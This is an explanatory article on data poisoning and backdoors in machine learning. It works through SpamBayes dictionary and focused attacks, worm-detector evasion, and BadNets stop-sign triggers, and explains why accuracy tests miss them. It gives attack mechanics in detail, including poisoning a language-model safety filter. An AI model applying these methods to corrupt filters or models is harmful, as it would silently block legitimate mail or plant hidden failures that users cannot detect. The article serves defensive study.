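# Data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning, and why accuracy tests miss them

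## How training data shapes a model, and what an accuracy test measures

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model learns. Some poisoned models make more mistakes. Others work normally until a particular pattern appears in the input, then give an answer the attacker chose beforehand. This planted behaviour is called a backdoor (or sometimes a "trojan"), and the pattern, object, word or circumstance that sets it off is called the trigger.

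The catalogue of machine learning attacks by the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a program that learned to recognise computer worms. The first backdoors in neural networks followed in 2017. There are a few real incidents, but they are harder to find than laboratory ones because an attacker needs some control over training. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations. Users taught it offensive statements in less than a day, and Microsoft took it down. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mis-train Gmail's spam filter so that other malicious mail would get through. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which poisoning was industry's largest concern about deploying machine learning.

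### Learning from labelled examples

Most of the research on poisoning concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an email or a photograph, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Nobody writes down the rule for doing so. Developers collect examples, attach the correct label to each, and run a training algorithm that looks for a rule whose answers match the labels. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, put the usual procedure in one line. Given pairs of an input x and its label y, the algorithm picks, from all the rules f that it can represent, the one with the smallest value of

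sum of loss(y, f(x)) over the training examples + λ × complexity(f)

The loss is a number that grows as the rule's answer gets further from the label. The second term penalises complicated rules, because they might just memorise the examples, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. A neural network has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training changes them in small steps, each chosen to lower the loss.

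The expression contains no information about what spam or a road sign is, so training can use any feature of the input that lowers the total. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, remark that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. By "feature" they mean any function that turns an input into a number, such as a measure of how furry an image is. For two possible labels, +1 and −1, they first shift each feature so that its average is zero, then call it useful if the average of label times feature, over all the data, is above zero. Training does not distinguish useful features that a person would recognise from those a person would never notice.

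In a toy experiment reported in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned where the stars and moons appeared but nothing useful about their appearance.

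Position was a spurious feature here, meaning a detail that correlates with a label in the data but has no real bearing on the right answer. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) formalizes this idea by splitting each input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it no longer does once the model is in use.

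Networks often rely on a shortcut even when the core feature is more reliable. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) explains why. One of its test cases is CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, where the task is to say whether the person is blond. Very few of the blond people in it are men, so models tend to use gender as a clue. Once a network can classify most of the pictures correctly and confidently this way, the loss on those pictures drops to almost zero, and little pressure remains to learn about hair. The network then fits the remaining exceptions one by one. An ordinarily trained classifier got 92.4% of the standard test pictures right, but only 50.5% in the group where it did worst, about the same as random guessing.

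An attacker can supply a spurious feature on purpose. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack that James Newsome and co-workers demonstrated in 2006 against Polygraph, a program that learned the signatures of malicious traffic. The attacker puts the same irrelevant details into every malicious sample in the training data. The program learns to require those details and misses later attacks that lack them.

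### The held-out test

A model can score perfectly on its own training examples by memorising them, so developers shuffle the labelled examples before training and set some aside as a held-out test set. A common rule of thumb, which the textbook mlr3book repeats, is to use two thirds for training and one third for testing. If the training set is too small, the test score underestimates how well the final model will perform. Luck has a large effect on the score when there are too few test examples.

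Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish a model's empirical error, its average error on the test set, from its expected error, the average error it would make on endless new inputs from the same population. An accuracy test gives the developer the empirical error, but the developer wants to know the expected error. Inferring the second from the first is sound if the test examples had no influence on the model, are independent draws from the population that the expected error refers to, and are numerous enough. This inference is harder to justify in security, because many learning methods assume that training data and later data come from the same distribution, and Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker with some control over either can easily break that assumption.

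Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. For a spam filter, it hides the important difference between losing a real message and letting through an advertisement. By convention, "positive" means that the filter flags the item, so a false positive is a harmless item that it flags, and a false negative is a harmful item that it lets through. A confusion matrix is a table that counts test examples by true label and predicted label. The one below comes from Packt's *Classifier performance evaluation*, a textbook chapter, and shows results for an unpoisoned naive Bayes spam filter, which weighs how often each word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail.

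| True label | Predicted legitimate | Predicted spam | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 1,098 | 93 | 1,191 |
| Spam | 43 | 473 | 516 |

The filter classified 1,571 of 1,707 messages correctly, an accuracy of 92.0%. It flagged 93 of the 1,191 legitimate messages as spam, a false positive rate of 7.8%, and missed 43 of the 516 spam messages, a false negative rate of 8.3%. With a test set of this size, chance could move the accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points either way.

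A useless model can have high accuracy. A filter that let everything through would be 69.8% accurate on these messages, because 69.8% of them are legitimate. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* gives an example in which only 0.01% of mail is spam, and there the same filter would be 99.99% accurate. The rates also depend on the threshold the operator chooses. Many filters give each message a probability of being spam and send it to the spam folder if that probability is above the threshold. A message with a probability of 0.51 goes to the spam folder if the threshold is 0.5 and to the inbox if it is 0.95. Raising the threshold generally reduces false positives but lets more spam through.

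The confusion matrix is more informative than accuracy because it separates the two kinds of error, but it shows only how many of each there were. The table would look the same whether the 93 legitimate messages in the wrong folder were a random assortment of newsletters or all came from one company.

### Measuring an attack, and how poisoning differs from an adversarial example

Researchers evaluate a backdoor by taking two measurements of the finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wanted. If someone adds the trigger to 200 test images and the model gives the attacker's chosen answer on 180 of them, the attack success rate is 90%, regardless of the model's clean accuracy. NIST adds that the trigger must be rare in normal operation,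 or the model would misbehave often enough to make its users suspicious.

Researchers measure the effort an attack requires by its poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls. For language models, some count this share in tokens, the word fragments that such models process, and others count it in whole examples. In 1993 Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a theorem, which Barreno and colleagues summarise, about the rate needed to ruin a model altogether. The developer wants a rule that errs on at most a share ε of new inputs, and the attacker has complete control over a share β of the training examples. If β is at least ε/(1 + ε), the attacker can in general prevent the developer from reaching that goal. For a target of 5% errors, the threshold is about 4.8% of the training data. The theorem concerns overall error in the worst case, so it sets no minimum poisoning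 rate for a backdoor, whose maker wants the overall error to stay low.

Poisoning is easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone alters to fool a trained model without changing the model itself. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, trace research on adversarial examples to work on evading spam filters a decade before 2014. They call it a misconception that the field began in 2014, the date many surveys give, when Christian Szegedy and co-workers fooled image classifiers with tiny changes to pictures. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, stress that poisoning does more lasting damage because it builds a fault into the model that persists wherever people deploy it, while an adversarial example disturbs a single input at the time of use.

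In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association during training and presents the trigger later. NIST notes that no other attack in the literature requires control of both training and test data. The attacker can choose the trigger pattern first and use training to make the model sensitive to it, whereas someone making an adversarial example has to search for a change to which the model is already sensitive.

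Still, the two attacks exploit the same property of training. Ilyas and colleagues took a standard collection of small photographs and picked a random new class for each one. They made barely visible changes to each photograph so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to the new class, then changed its label to match. To a person, the collection now looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". Yet a new classifier trained only on this collection reached good accuracy on unaltered test pictures. The faint patterns behind adversarial examples can therefore be real predictive features of the data. A classifier learns them because they help to predict the label, which is also why it would learn a poisoner's trigger.

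### Eight kinds of attack on a spam filter

Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks on learning systems along three axes. An attack is causative if it influences the training data, and exploratory if it only sends inputs to a trained model. It violates integrity if harmful items get through as false negatives, and availability if it keeps legitimate items from users, usually as false positives. It is targeted if the attacker cares about one particular item, and indiscriminate if any item in a broad class will do. Barreno and colleagues illustrated the eight combinations with hypothetical attacks on a spam filter.

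In a causative integrity attack, a spammer who knows that the filter retrains on recent mail sends innocent messages containing the words of a future advertisement in a different order. A filter that only counts single words treats the messages and the advertisement alike, so it learns to associate those words with legitimate mail. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one fixed advertisement to deliver, and indiscriminate if any of many variants would serve. In a causative availability attack, the attacker sends spam that also contains words from ordinary correspondence, so the filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block real mail. The aim may be to stop one expected message or to make the whole inbox unusable.

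An exploratory integrity attack leaves the filter unchanged and disguises the spam, for example by replacing words typical of spam with less common synonyms. The disguised message is an adversarial example. A targeted attacker needs one specific message to arrive, while an indiscriminate one can try several campaigns and keep whichever gets through. An exploratory availability attack need not make the filter misclassify anything. The attacker sends spam to thousands of strangers with the victim's address as the sender, and the victim's inbox fills with bounce notices, holiday replies and angry complaints until the real mail is impossible to find. The attack may target one person or any of several inboxes. Barreno and colleagues concede that exploratory availability attacks on the learning component itself are uncommon. Someone who wants to disrupt a service and has no influence over training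 usually has simpler ways to do it.

Backdoors fit this scheme imperfectly. They are causative and usually attack integrity, but on the third axis they fall between targeted and indiscriminate, because almost any input can fail once it contains the trigger and very few fail without it. Cinà and colleagues therefore list backdoor poisoning separately from indiscriminate and targeted poisoning. According to NIST, poisoning aimed at availability usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy, because it makes the model worse overall. Targeted and backdoor poisoning change the answers on only a small set of inputs.

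### What the attacker controls

Attackers also differ in how much of the training process they can access, and a held-out test can fail to detect attacks at any level of access.

Some attackers can contribute only a few training examples. Anyone can send mail to a filter that retrains on incoming messages, or upload a file to a service that learns from uploads. NIST cites a case at VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, where someone submitted many similar samples of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify that family. These attackers often cannot choose the labels, which in malware detection, for instance, may come from antivirus signatures. They can use clean-label poisoning, in which every corrupted example carries a label that a human checker would accept.

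Other attackers work through a public source. Developers of large models collect data from open datasets, websites and outside vendors, and Zhao and colleagues consider it impractical to inspect that much data example by example. Material that an attacker places in such a source can reach every developer who collects from it, even if the attacker doesn't know who they are. NIST warns that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets used in training.

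The most powerful attacker runs the whole training process. Cinà and colleagues describe a customer who lacks computing power, so hands a dataset to a firm and gets back a finished model. The firm can change examples and labels, and can also tamper with the training code or the model's weights, which NIST classes separately as model poisoning. A developer who downloads a ready-made network from an untrusted source and retrains only its last part also depends on an outsider, but to a lesser degree. A customer who outsources training can still check the model's accuracy on separate examples before accepting it, but Tekeste and colleagues note that a model with a backdoor can pass that check because it performs well on clean inputs.

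## Harmless words that make a mail filter block legitimate messages

In a 2004 post on the blog Freedom to Tinker, the computer scientist Ed Felten described how a spammer could block messages containing a particular word by adding that word to ordinary spam, so that filters learned to treat it as a sign of spam. Felten expected this to work poorly for words already common in a user's legitimate mail, but it might work for a word about to become common, such as the name of a person in the news.

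Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tested a broader version of the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. To every spam message they added 102 words picked at random from the 1,000 most common in English. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 85% to 67%, which works out to roughly 235 legitimate messages wrongly flagged, up from about 87. They doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, because all the most active spammers would have to cooperate and any one of them could gain by leaving the extra words out. Filters that had already learned from plenty of clean mail would also change slowly.

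In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that about a hundred messages could be enough to make a filter block legitimate mail. They attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, perhaps weekly, on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of an email but has little control over the header, and the filter always learns the attacker's emails as spam. Since the emails really are spam, this is clean-label poisoning. Both attacks are causative availability attacks in the classification by Barreno and colleagues.

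### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every word a score between 0 (typical of legitimate mail) and 1 (typical of spam). Let a be the share of the spam in the training data that contains the word w, and b the share of the legitimate mail that contains it. The raw score is

raw(w) = a / (a + b)

A word's raw score is 1 if it occurs only in spam and 0.5 if it is equally common in spam and legitimate mail.

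Raw scores are unreliable for rare words, since a word that has appeared once, in a single spam message, would already score 1. SpamBayes therefore smooths the score by mixing it with a prior value x, the score it assumes for a word it has never seen:

f(w) = (s × x + n × raw(w)) / (s + n)

Here n is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s is the strength of the prior, measured in messages. If s is 1 and x is 0.5, a word that appears in no legitimate mail scores 0.75 if it appears in one spam message and 0.995 if it appears in 100.

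To classify a new message, SpamBayes takes the words whose scores are furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, and ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines the scores of these k words using a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher developed for pooling independent significance tests:

H = 1 − C(−2 × sum of ln f(w))

S = 1 − C(−2 × sum of ln(1 − f(w)))

message score = (1 + H − S) / 2

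C is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-square distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. It gives the probability that such a sum would be no larger than the observed one if the k scores were independent random numbers between 0 and 1. When most words score close to 1, their logarithms are close to zero, so the sum in the first line is small and H is close to 1. The sum in the second line is large, so S is close to 0 and the message score is close to 1. Words that score close to 0 have the opposite effect, and weak or conflicting evidence gives a message score near 0.5.

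With the default settings, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score is 0.15 or lower, spam if its score is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider labeling a legitimate message unsure almost as harmful as labeling it spam. Some mail programs put unsure messages in a separate folder, where users have to look for them. Others leave them in the inbox, so the filter saves users little work.

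An attacker can exploit two properties of these formulas. Putting a word in an attack email raises that word's score and has little effect on other words' scores, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's future mail therefore does best to include as many words as possible, while one who knows exactly which message to block needs only the words in that message. Nelson and colleagues tested both kinds of attack.

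### The dictionary attack

In the dictionary attack, each attack email contains a long list of words. One version used the 98,568 words of an English spelling dictionary. Another used the 90,000 most frequent words, including slang and common misspellings, in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The researchers also simulated an ideal attack containing every word that could occur.

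Nelson and colleagues drew an inbox of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 messages built around emails from the energy company Enron. They tested the filter by tenfold cross-validation, which means dividing the messages into ten parts and testing on each part after training on the other nine.

With 101 attack emails, or 1% of the training messages, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The spelling dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and misspellings that people write. The ideal attack soon made the filter label all legitimate mail as spam.

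The attacker's share of the training data is much larger when measured in tokens rather than messages. With 204 attack emails, about 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so roughly 86% of the training text came from the attacker. SpamBayes counts how many messages contain a word, regardless of length, so a single huge email can shift the scores of tens of thousands of words. Mason (2008), in *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list by one of the researchers behind the 2004 experiment, suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from any one message.

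### The focused attack

In a focused attack, the attacker tries to block one expected message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the customer spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. If bids follow a common template, the contractor can also guess much of the remaining wording.

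For each trial, the researchers chose a legitimate email at random as the target and simulated an attacker who guessed each of its words with a fixed probability. They used 20 targets and an inbox of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack email had the header of a real spam message. With 300 attack emails, or 6% of the original inbox (the paper prints 16%, which does not match its counts), an attacker who guessed 30% of the target's words changed the target's classification 60% of the time. With 100 attack emails and half of the words guessed, the success rate was 32%.

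*Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms* (Barreno, 2008), a doctoral thesis by one of the same researchers, reports stronger results from a rerun with 200 attacks. With 300 emails, an attacker who knew half of the words changed the classification of every target, and 75% of the targets ended up as spam. Even 100 emails worked nearly every time. The two experiments' success rates, 32% and nearly 100%, differ so much that the exact figures deserve little weight, but both experiments found that a partial guess often works.

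Nelson and colleagues looked at individual word scores to see why. The scores of words the attacker guessed rose sharply, while the scores of other words fell only slightly. They fell because the attack emails added to the total amount of spam without containing those words, so the share of spam that contained them shrank.

Messages with predictable wording are especially vulnerable. In *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*, Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz (2017) poisoned a spam filter against emails from the online voting system Helios and found that they could easily suppress genuine ones.

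### A phishing example

The same formulas can show how small the effect of a focused attack is on a test score. Suppose a company trains a filter of this type to detect phishing, meaning emails that impersonate someone in order to steal passwords or money. The training data contain 5,000 legitimate and 5,000 phishing messages. A certain business word, perhaps the name of a supplier, occurs in 20 of the legitimate messages and none of the phishing ones. Its raw score is 0, and with a prior strength of 1 and a prior of 0.5 its smoothed score is

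(1 × 0.5 + 20 × 0) / 21 ≈ 0.02

An attacker then sends 100 phishing messages containing the word, and the company correctly labels them as phishing. These messages make up about 1% of the enlarged training set. The word now occurs in 100 of 5,100 phishing messages, or 1.96%, and still in 20 of 5,000 legitimate ones, or 0.4%. Its raw score is 1.96 / (1.96 + 0.4), or about 0.83, and smoothing barely changes that because the score is based on 120 messages. The word is now a fairly strong sign of phishing, although it was a strong sign of legitimate mail before the attack.

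One such word rarely changes how the filter classifies a message, because the filter also considers the other words. For example, the score of a legitimate message from the supplier might depend on ten words that each started at 0.02. The table shows the effect as the attacker raises more of these words to 0.83.

| Words raised to 0.83 | Message score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | legitimate |
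| 1 | below 0.001 | legitimate |
| 4 | 0.09 | legitimate |
| 5 | 0.20 | unsure |
| 8 | 0.74 | unsure |
| 9 | 0.95 | phishing |
| 10 | 0.99 | phishing |

This pattern arises because H depends on the sum of −ln f(w), to which a word that scores 0.02 adds about 3.7 and a word that scores 0.83 adds only 0.2. If the attacker poisons one word, the other nine keep the sum very large, so H stays near 0. Once the attacker has poisoned most of the words, the sum becomes small and H rises towards 1. Poisoning ten words needn't take more emails than poisoning one, since the same 100 messages can contain all ten.

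Suppose the company tests the filter on 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 phishing messages. The supplier's words appeared in 20 of the 5,000 legitimate training messages, so about 4 of the 1,000 legitimate test messages should contain them. The starting error counts in the table below are invented for illustration, and "flagged" includes messages that the filter is unsure about. The last two rows apply the 36% error rate of the Usenet dictionary attack to the same test.

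| Training data | True label | Passed as legitimate | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Legitimate | 990 | 10 |
| Clean | Phishing | 30 | 970 |
| Focused attack | Legitimate | 986 | 14 |
| Focused attack | Phishing | 30 | 970 |
| Dictionary attack | Legitimate | 640 | 360 |
| Dictionary attack | Phishing | 30 | 970 |

The focused attack can add at most 4 false positives, because only 4 legitimate test messages contain the targeted words. Accuracy falls from 98.0% to 97.8%, even though the company may have stopped receiving all mail from one supplier. On a fresh sample of 2,000 messages, chance could move accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points either way. To detect the attack, someone would have to read the 14 flagged messages and notice that 4 came from the same sender.

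The test may even make the poisoned filter look more accurate than it is. If the company picks its test messages at random from the same incoming mail, they will include some of the attacker's emails. Those emails are labeled "phishing" and full of words that the filter now associates with phishing, so it will probably classify them correctly.

A dictionary attack is obvious in the confusion matrix, because false positives rise from 10 to 360 and accuracy drops to 80.5%. In a follow-up experiment with inboxes of about 1,000 messages, the Berkeley researchers found that a 1% Usenet attack cut the filter's accuracy on legitimate mail from 97% to 47%. Almost every message now looked more like spam, so the share of spam labelled as spam rose from 80% to 99%, and a test of spam detection alone would have shown an improvement.

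### Earlier attacks on worm detectors

Security researchers had already found similar weaknesses in programs that learn to recognise computer worms. In their 2006 paper *Paragraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song studied attackers whose training samples all had correct labels. They attacked Polygraph, which compares suspicious network traffic with innocent traffic to produce a signature for blocking the worm. In the attack mentioned earlier, the worm's author adds irrelevant details to early copies and later leaves them out. In a simulated outbreak among a million vulnerable machines, Polygraph stopped an ordinary shape-changing worm after about 5,000 infections, but a worm that used this trick infected 330,000 machines.

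Another of their attacks, the correlated outlier attack, is closer to the poisoning of SpamBayes. It works against a version of Polygraph that adds up evidence from separate features, much as a spam filter does. The attacker finds a group of features that occur together in one kind of harmless request, then puts a few of them into each copy of the worm. The program learns to treat each of these features as suspicious, so a harmless request that contains the whole group scores as more suspicious than the worm itself. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the program will either block those harmless requests or let every copy of the worm through.

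Polygraph's designers had reported that it still worked when 80% of the suspicious pool was unrelated traffic. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, defeated it with about 50% noise. The worm sends a decoy with each real copy of itself. The decoy shares random strings with that copy but lacks the bytes the worm needs to break into a machine. Polygraph groups similar traffic together, so it pairs each copy with its decoy and builds a signature from their shared strings, which do not appear in any other copy. Its tolerance of accidental noise therefore did not reliably predict its tolerance of noise designed by an attacker.

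### Rejecting emails that make the filter worse

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), which measures the effect of each new email before the filter learns from it. The defender draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages from existing mail, then trains one filter on the 20 messages alone and another on the 20 plus the new email. The defender compares the two filters' errors on the 50 test messages and repeats the process until it has been done five times with different samples. If the new email made the results much worse on average, the defender rejects it.

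The researchers tested RONI on 120 ordinary spam messages and on seven variants of the dictionary attack, repeating each variant 15 times. Adding one dictionary email reduced the number of legitimate test messages the filter classified correctly, out of roughly 25, by at least 6.8 on average. An ordinary spam message reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between these two numbers caught every dictionary email and rejected no ordinary spam.

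RONI could not separate focused attack emails from ordinary spam. A dictionary email raises the scores of words found in nearly all mail, so almost any sample of 50 messages will show the damage. A focused email targets a message that has not arrived yet, and the defender's existing mail may contain nothing like it. In the phishing example, only 0.4% of legitimate messages contain the supplier's words, so a sample of 25 has about a 10% chance of including at least one such message. The follow-up experiment found that RONI removed 7% of focused emails when the attacker knew a tenth of the target's words, and 25% when the attacker knew them all. It also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail and made training roughly a hundred times slower.

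Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of both legitimate mail and spam, so spam may still score higher than legitimate mail. The defender trains a filter on half of the data, scores the other half, and chooses new thresholds that separate spam from legitimate mail. With these thresholds, the filter never labelled legitimate mail as spam during the attack, but it labelled almost all spam as unsure, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. New thresholds seem unlikely to help against a focused attack, because it raises its target's score but leaves most other scores unchanged.

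### Attempts to skew filters in use

In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) reviewed the early evidence and noticed that opinions tended to follow commercial interests. Companies that sold other kinds of filter said poisoning worked, while makers of filters like SpamBayes said it did not. Graham-Cumming, who worked on the POPFile spam filter, also tested an attack meant to get more spam delivered. It filled the filter's memory with spam messages that each contained one random eight-letter word, which diluted the evidence against real spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of 3,417 real spam messages through. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

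Nelson and colleagues needed far fewer messages two years later, partly because they wanted to block legitimate mail rather than get spam delivered. When a filter learns an attacker's emails as spam, it raises the spam scores of the words in them, which makes it more likely to block legitimate mail containing those words. Getting spam delivered is easier if the attacker can make the filter learn some messages as legitimate. Mason wrote in 2008 that he had not seen spammers use the common-word attack in the four years since he and his co-authors described it.

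Spammers did find a way to influence the labels. Large webmail services let users report that a message in the spam folder is not spam, and use these reports to improve their filters. In *Spam or ham?*, Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011) studied four months of such reports from a large provider. They found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that the addresses sending it could keep doing so for longer. Their detection method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

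Gmail has faced the same tactic. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), a first-hand account of Google's defences, reports that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly marked huge amounts of spam as legitimate, with at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. These attackers wanted spam to get through, so their campaigns are not evidence that anyone has used a dictionary or focused attack outside a laboratory. Bursztein also describes attempts to use feedback against legitimate content elsewhere, such as a 2017 campaign in which users of the message board 4chan gave CNN's app thousands of one-star ratings.

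Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, and running each new classifier alongside the old one on the same traffic to see how many answers change. He also recommends a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release. That set should reveal a broad shift in the filter's behaviour, but it would catch a focused attack only if it included messages like the target. Gmail combines several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who skews one component may not change the final decision. Nelson and colleagues made a similar point about SpamAssassin, a widely used filter in which a learner like the one in SpamBayes is only one of several components.

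Poisoning can still make a modern filter block harmless text. In *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1% of the training examples for a language-model safety filter and got it to flag up to 100% of harmless queries that had a chosen feature.

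## A sticker that turns a stop sign into a speed limit

The attacks on SpamBayes used no trigger. *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University, planted backdoors in image classifiers, with triggers such as a yellow sticky note. NIST calls this the first backdoor poisoning attack, and notes that Chen and co-workers introduced backdoors with a blended trigger at about the same time.

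### Buying a trained network

Training large image networks took weeks on many processors, so users often paid a cloud service to do it. Two days before a major conference deadline in 2017, demand pushed the price of one Amazon machine to its maximum of $144 an hour.

Gu and colleagues study this kind of outsourced training. The user specifies the design of the network, including the number and size of its layers, keeps a private held-out set, and accepts the weights that the trainer sends back only if

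accuracy on the private set ≥ a*

The target a* may come from experience, a contract, or a simpler model the user trained in-house. A malicious trainer never sees the private set but controls the rest of the training. The network has to reach a* and also give a wrong answer whenever the trigger is present.

The user specified the network's design and would notice extra parts. This rules out the easy method, which is to add a second network that looks for the trigger and a final stage that switches to the false answer if the trigger is there. The trainer instead poisons the training data to find weights that make the ordinary network both classify pictures and give the false answer when the trigger appears.

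### How false copies teach a second rule

The trainer copies some of the training pictures, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them false labels. The originals stay in the data with their true labels.

Training then favours a network that uses the trigger. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the example's label. Suppose one picture has the label "stop" and its copy, with a yellow square added, has the label "speed limit". A network that ignores the square gives both pictures the same probabilities. If it gives "stop" a probability of q, "speed limit" can get at most 1 − q, so the total loss on the pair is at least

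−ln q − ln(1 − q)

If a network ignores the square, its total loss on the two pictures is smallest when q is 0.5, where it equals 2 × ln 2, or about 1.39. A network that responds to the square can bring the loss on both pictures close to zero, because the square is a spurious feature that predicts the false label perfectly. No clean picture contains the square, so the rule the network learns for it need not conflict with the rule it uses for clean pictures.

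### One bright pixel on a handwritten digit

Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A network trained on clean data classified 99.5% of the test pictures correctly. The trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of them in the bottom right corner, which was always dark in the original pictures.

In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network read one particular digit as another. The researchers tried all 90 pairs of digits with the one-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean pictures was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than the honestly trained network's, and for some pairs slightly lower. On triggered pictures, the network failed to output the attacker's chosen digit at most 0.09% of the time.

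In the "all-to-all" version, the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one up, so it labelled a triggered 3 as a 4. The network still had to recognise the digit to give the wrong answer the attacker had chosen. It gave that answer for over 99% of triggered pictures, and its error on clean pictures was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the network without the backdoor.

The attack worked when 10% of the training pictures were poisoned copies. A larger share made the trigger more reliable but increased the errors on clean pictures. The 10% share is large compared with the 1% of messages that crippled SpamBayes, but someone who runs the whole training process can poison that many pictures.

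### Stop signs

The road-sign experiment used 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs, sorted into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The network was a Faster R-CNN, a type of object detector, which finds and classifies the objects in a picture and marks each one with a labeled box.

Gu and colleagues tested three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. They digitally pasted these near the bottom of stop signs, scaled them to fit, and changed the labels of those signs to "speed limit". They do not give the poisoning rate for this experiment. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the honest network and the three backdoored ones.

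| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average, clean signs | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

All three backdoors worked on more than 90% of stop signs with the trigger. On clean signs, the network with the flower trigger had slightly higher average accuracy than the network without a backdoor. The yellow square lowered average accuracy by 0.7 points and the bomb by 2.9, so a user who required 88% would have rejected the network with the bomb trigger.

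In another attack, the yellow square made the network give a random wrong label to any type of sign. Accuracy on signs with the square fell to 1.3%. The backdoor caused most of that drop, since the square lowered the accuracy of the network without the backdoor only from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably by hiding part of each sign.

The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. A backdoor learned from digital squares could therefore respond to a real object, although one photograph can't show how reliably.

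### What an inspector could have concluded

Accuracy on speed-limit signs fell by 5.4 points with the yellow square, 12.0 with the bomb, 3.6 with the flower and 5.1 in the random-label attack. These drops are harder to see in the overall averages because speed limits were only about 23% of the test signs, judging from the averages in the table. Even the 12-point fall moved the overall figure by less than 3 points.

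Gu and colleagues do not discuss this pattern. It may have arisen because the poisoned data put pictures of stop signs into the speed-limit class, which made that class harder to learn. Across all four backdoored networks, poisoning seems to have caused a real reduction in performance.

An inspector would probably have had no honest network for comparison, since the user was paying someone else to do the training. Speed-limit signs were the honest network's weakest class too. An inspector who saw 82.9% for that class could reasonably conclude that speed limits are hard to recognise and ask for more pictures of them.

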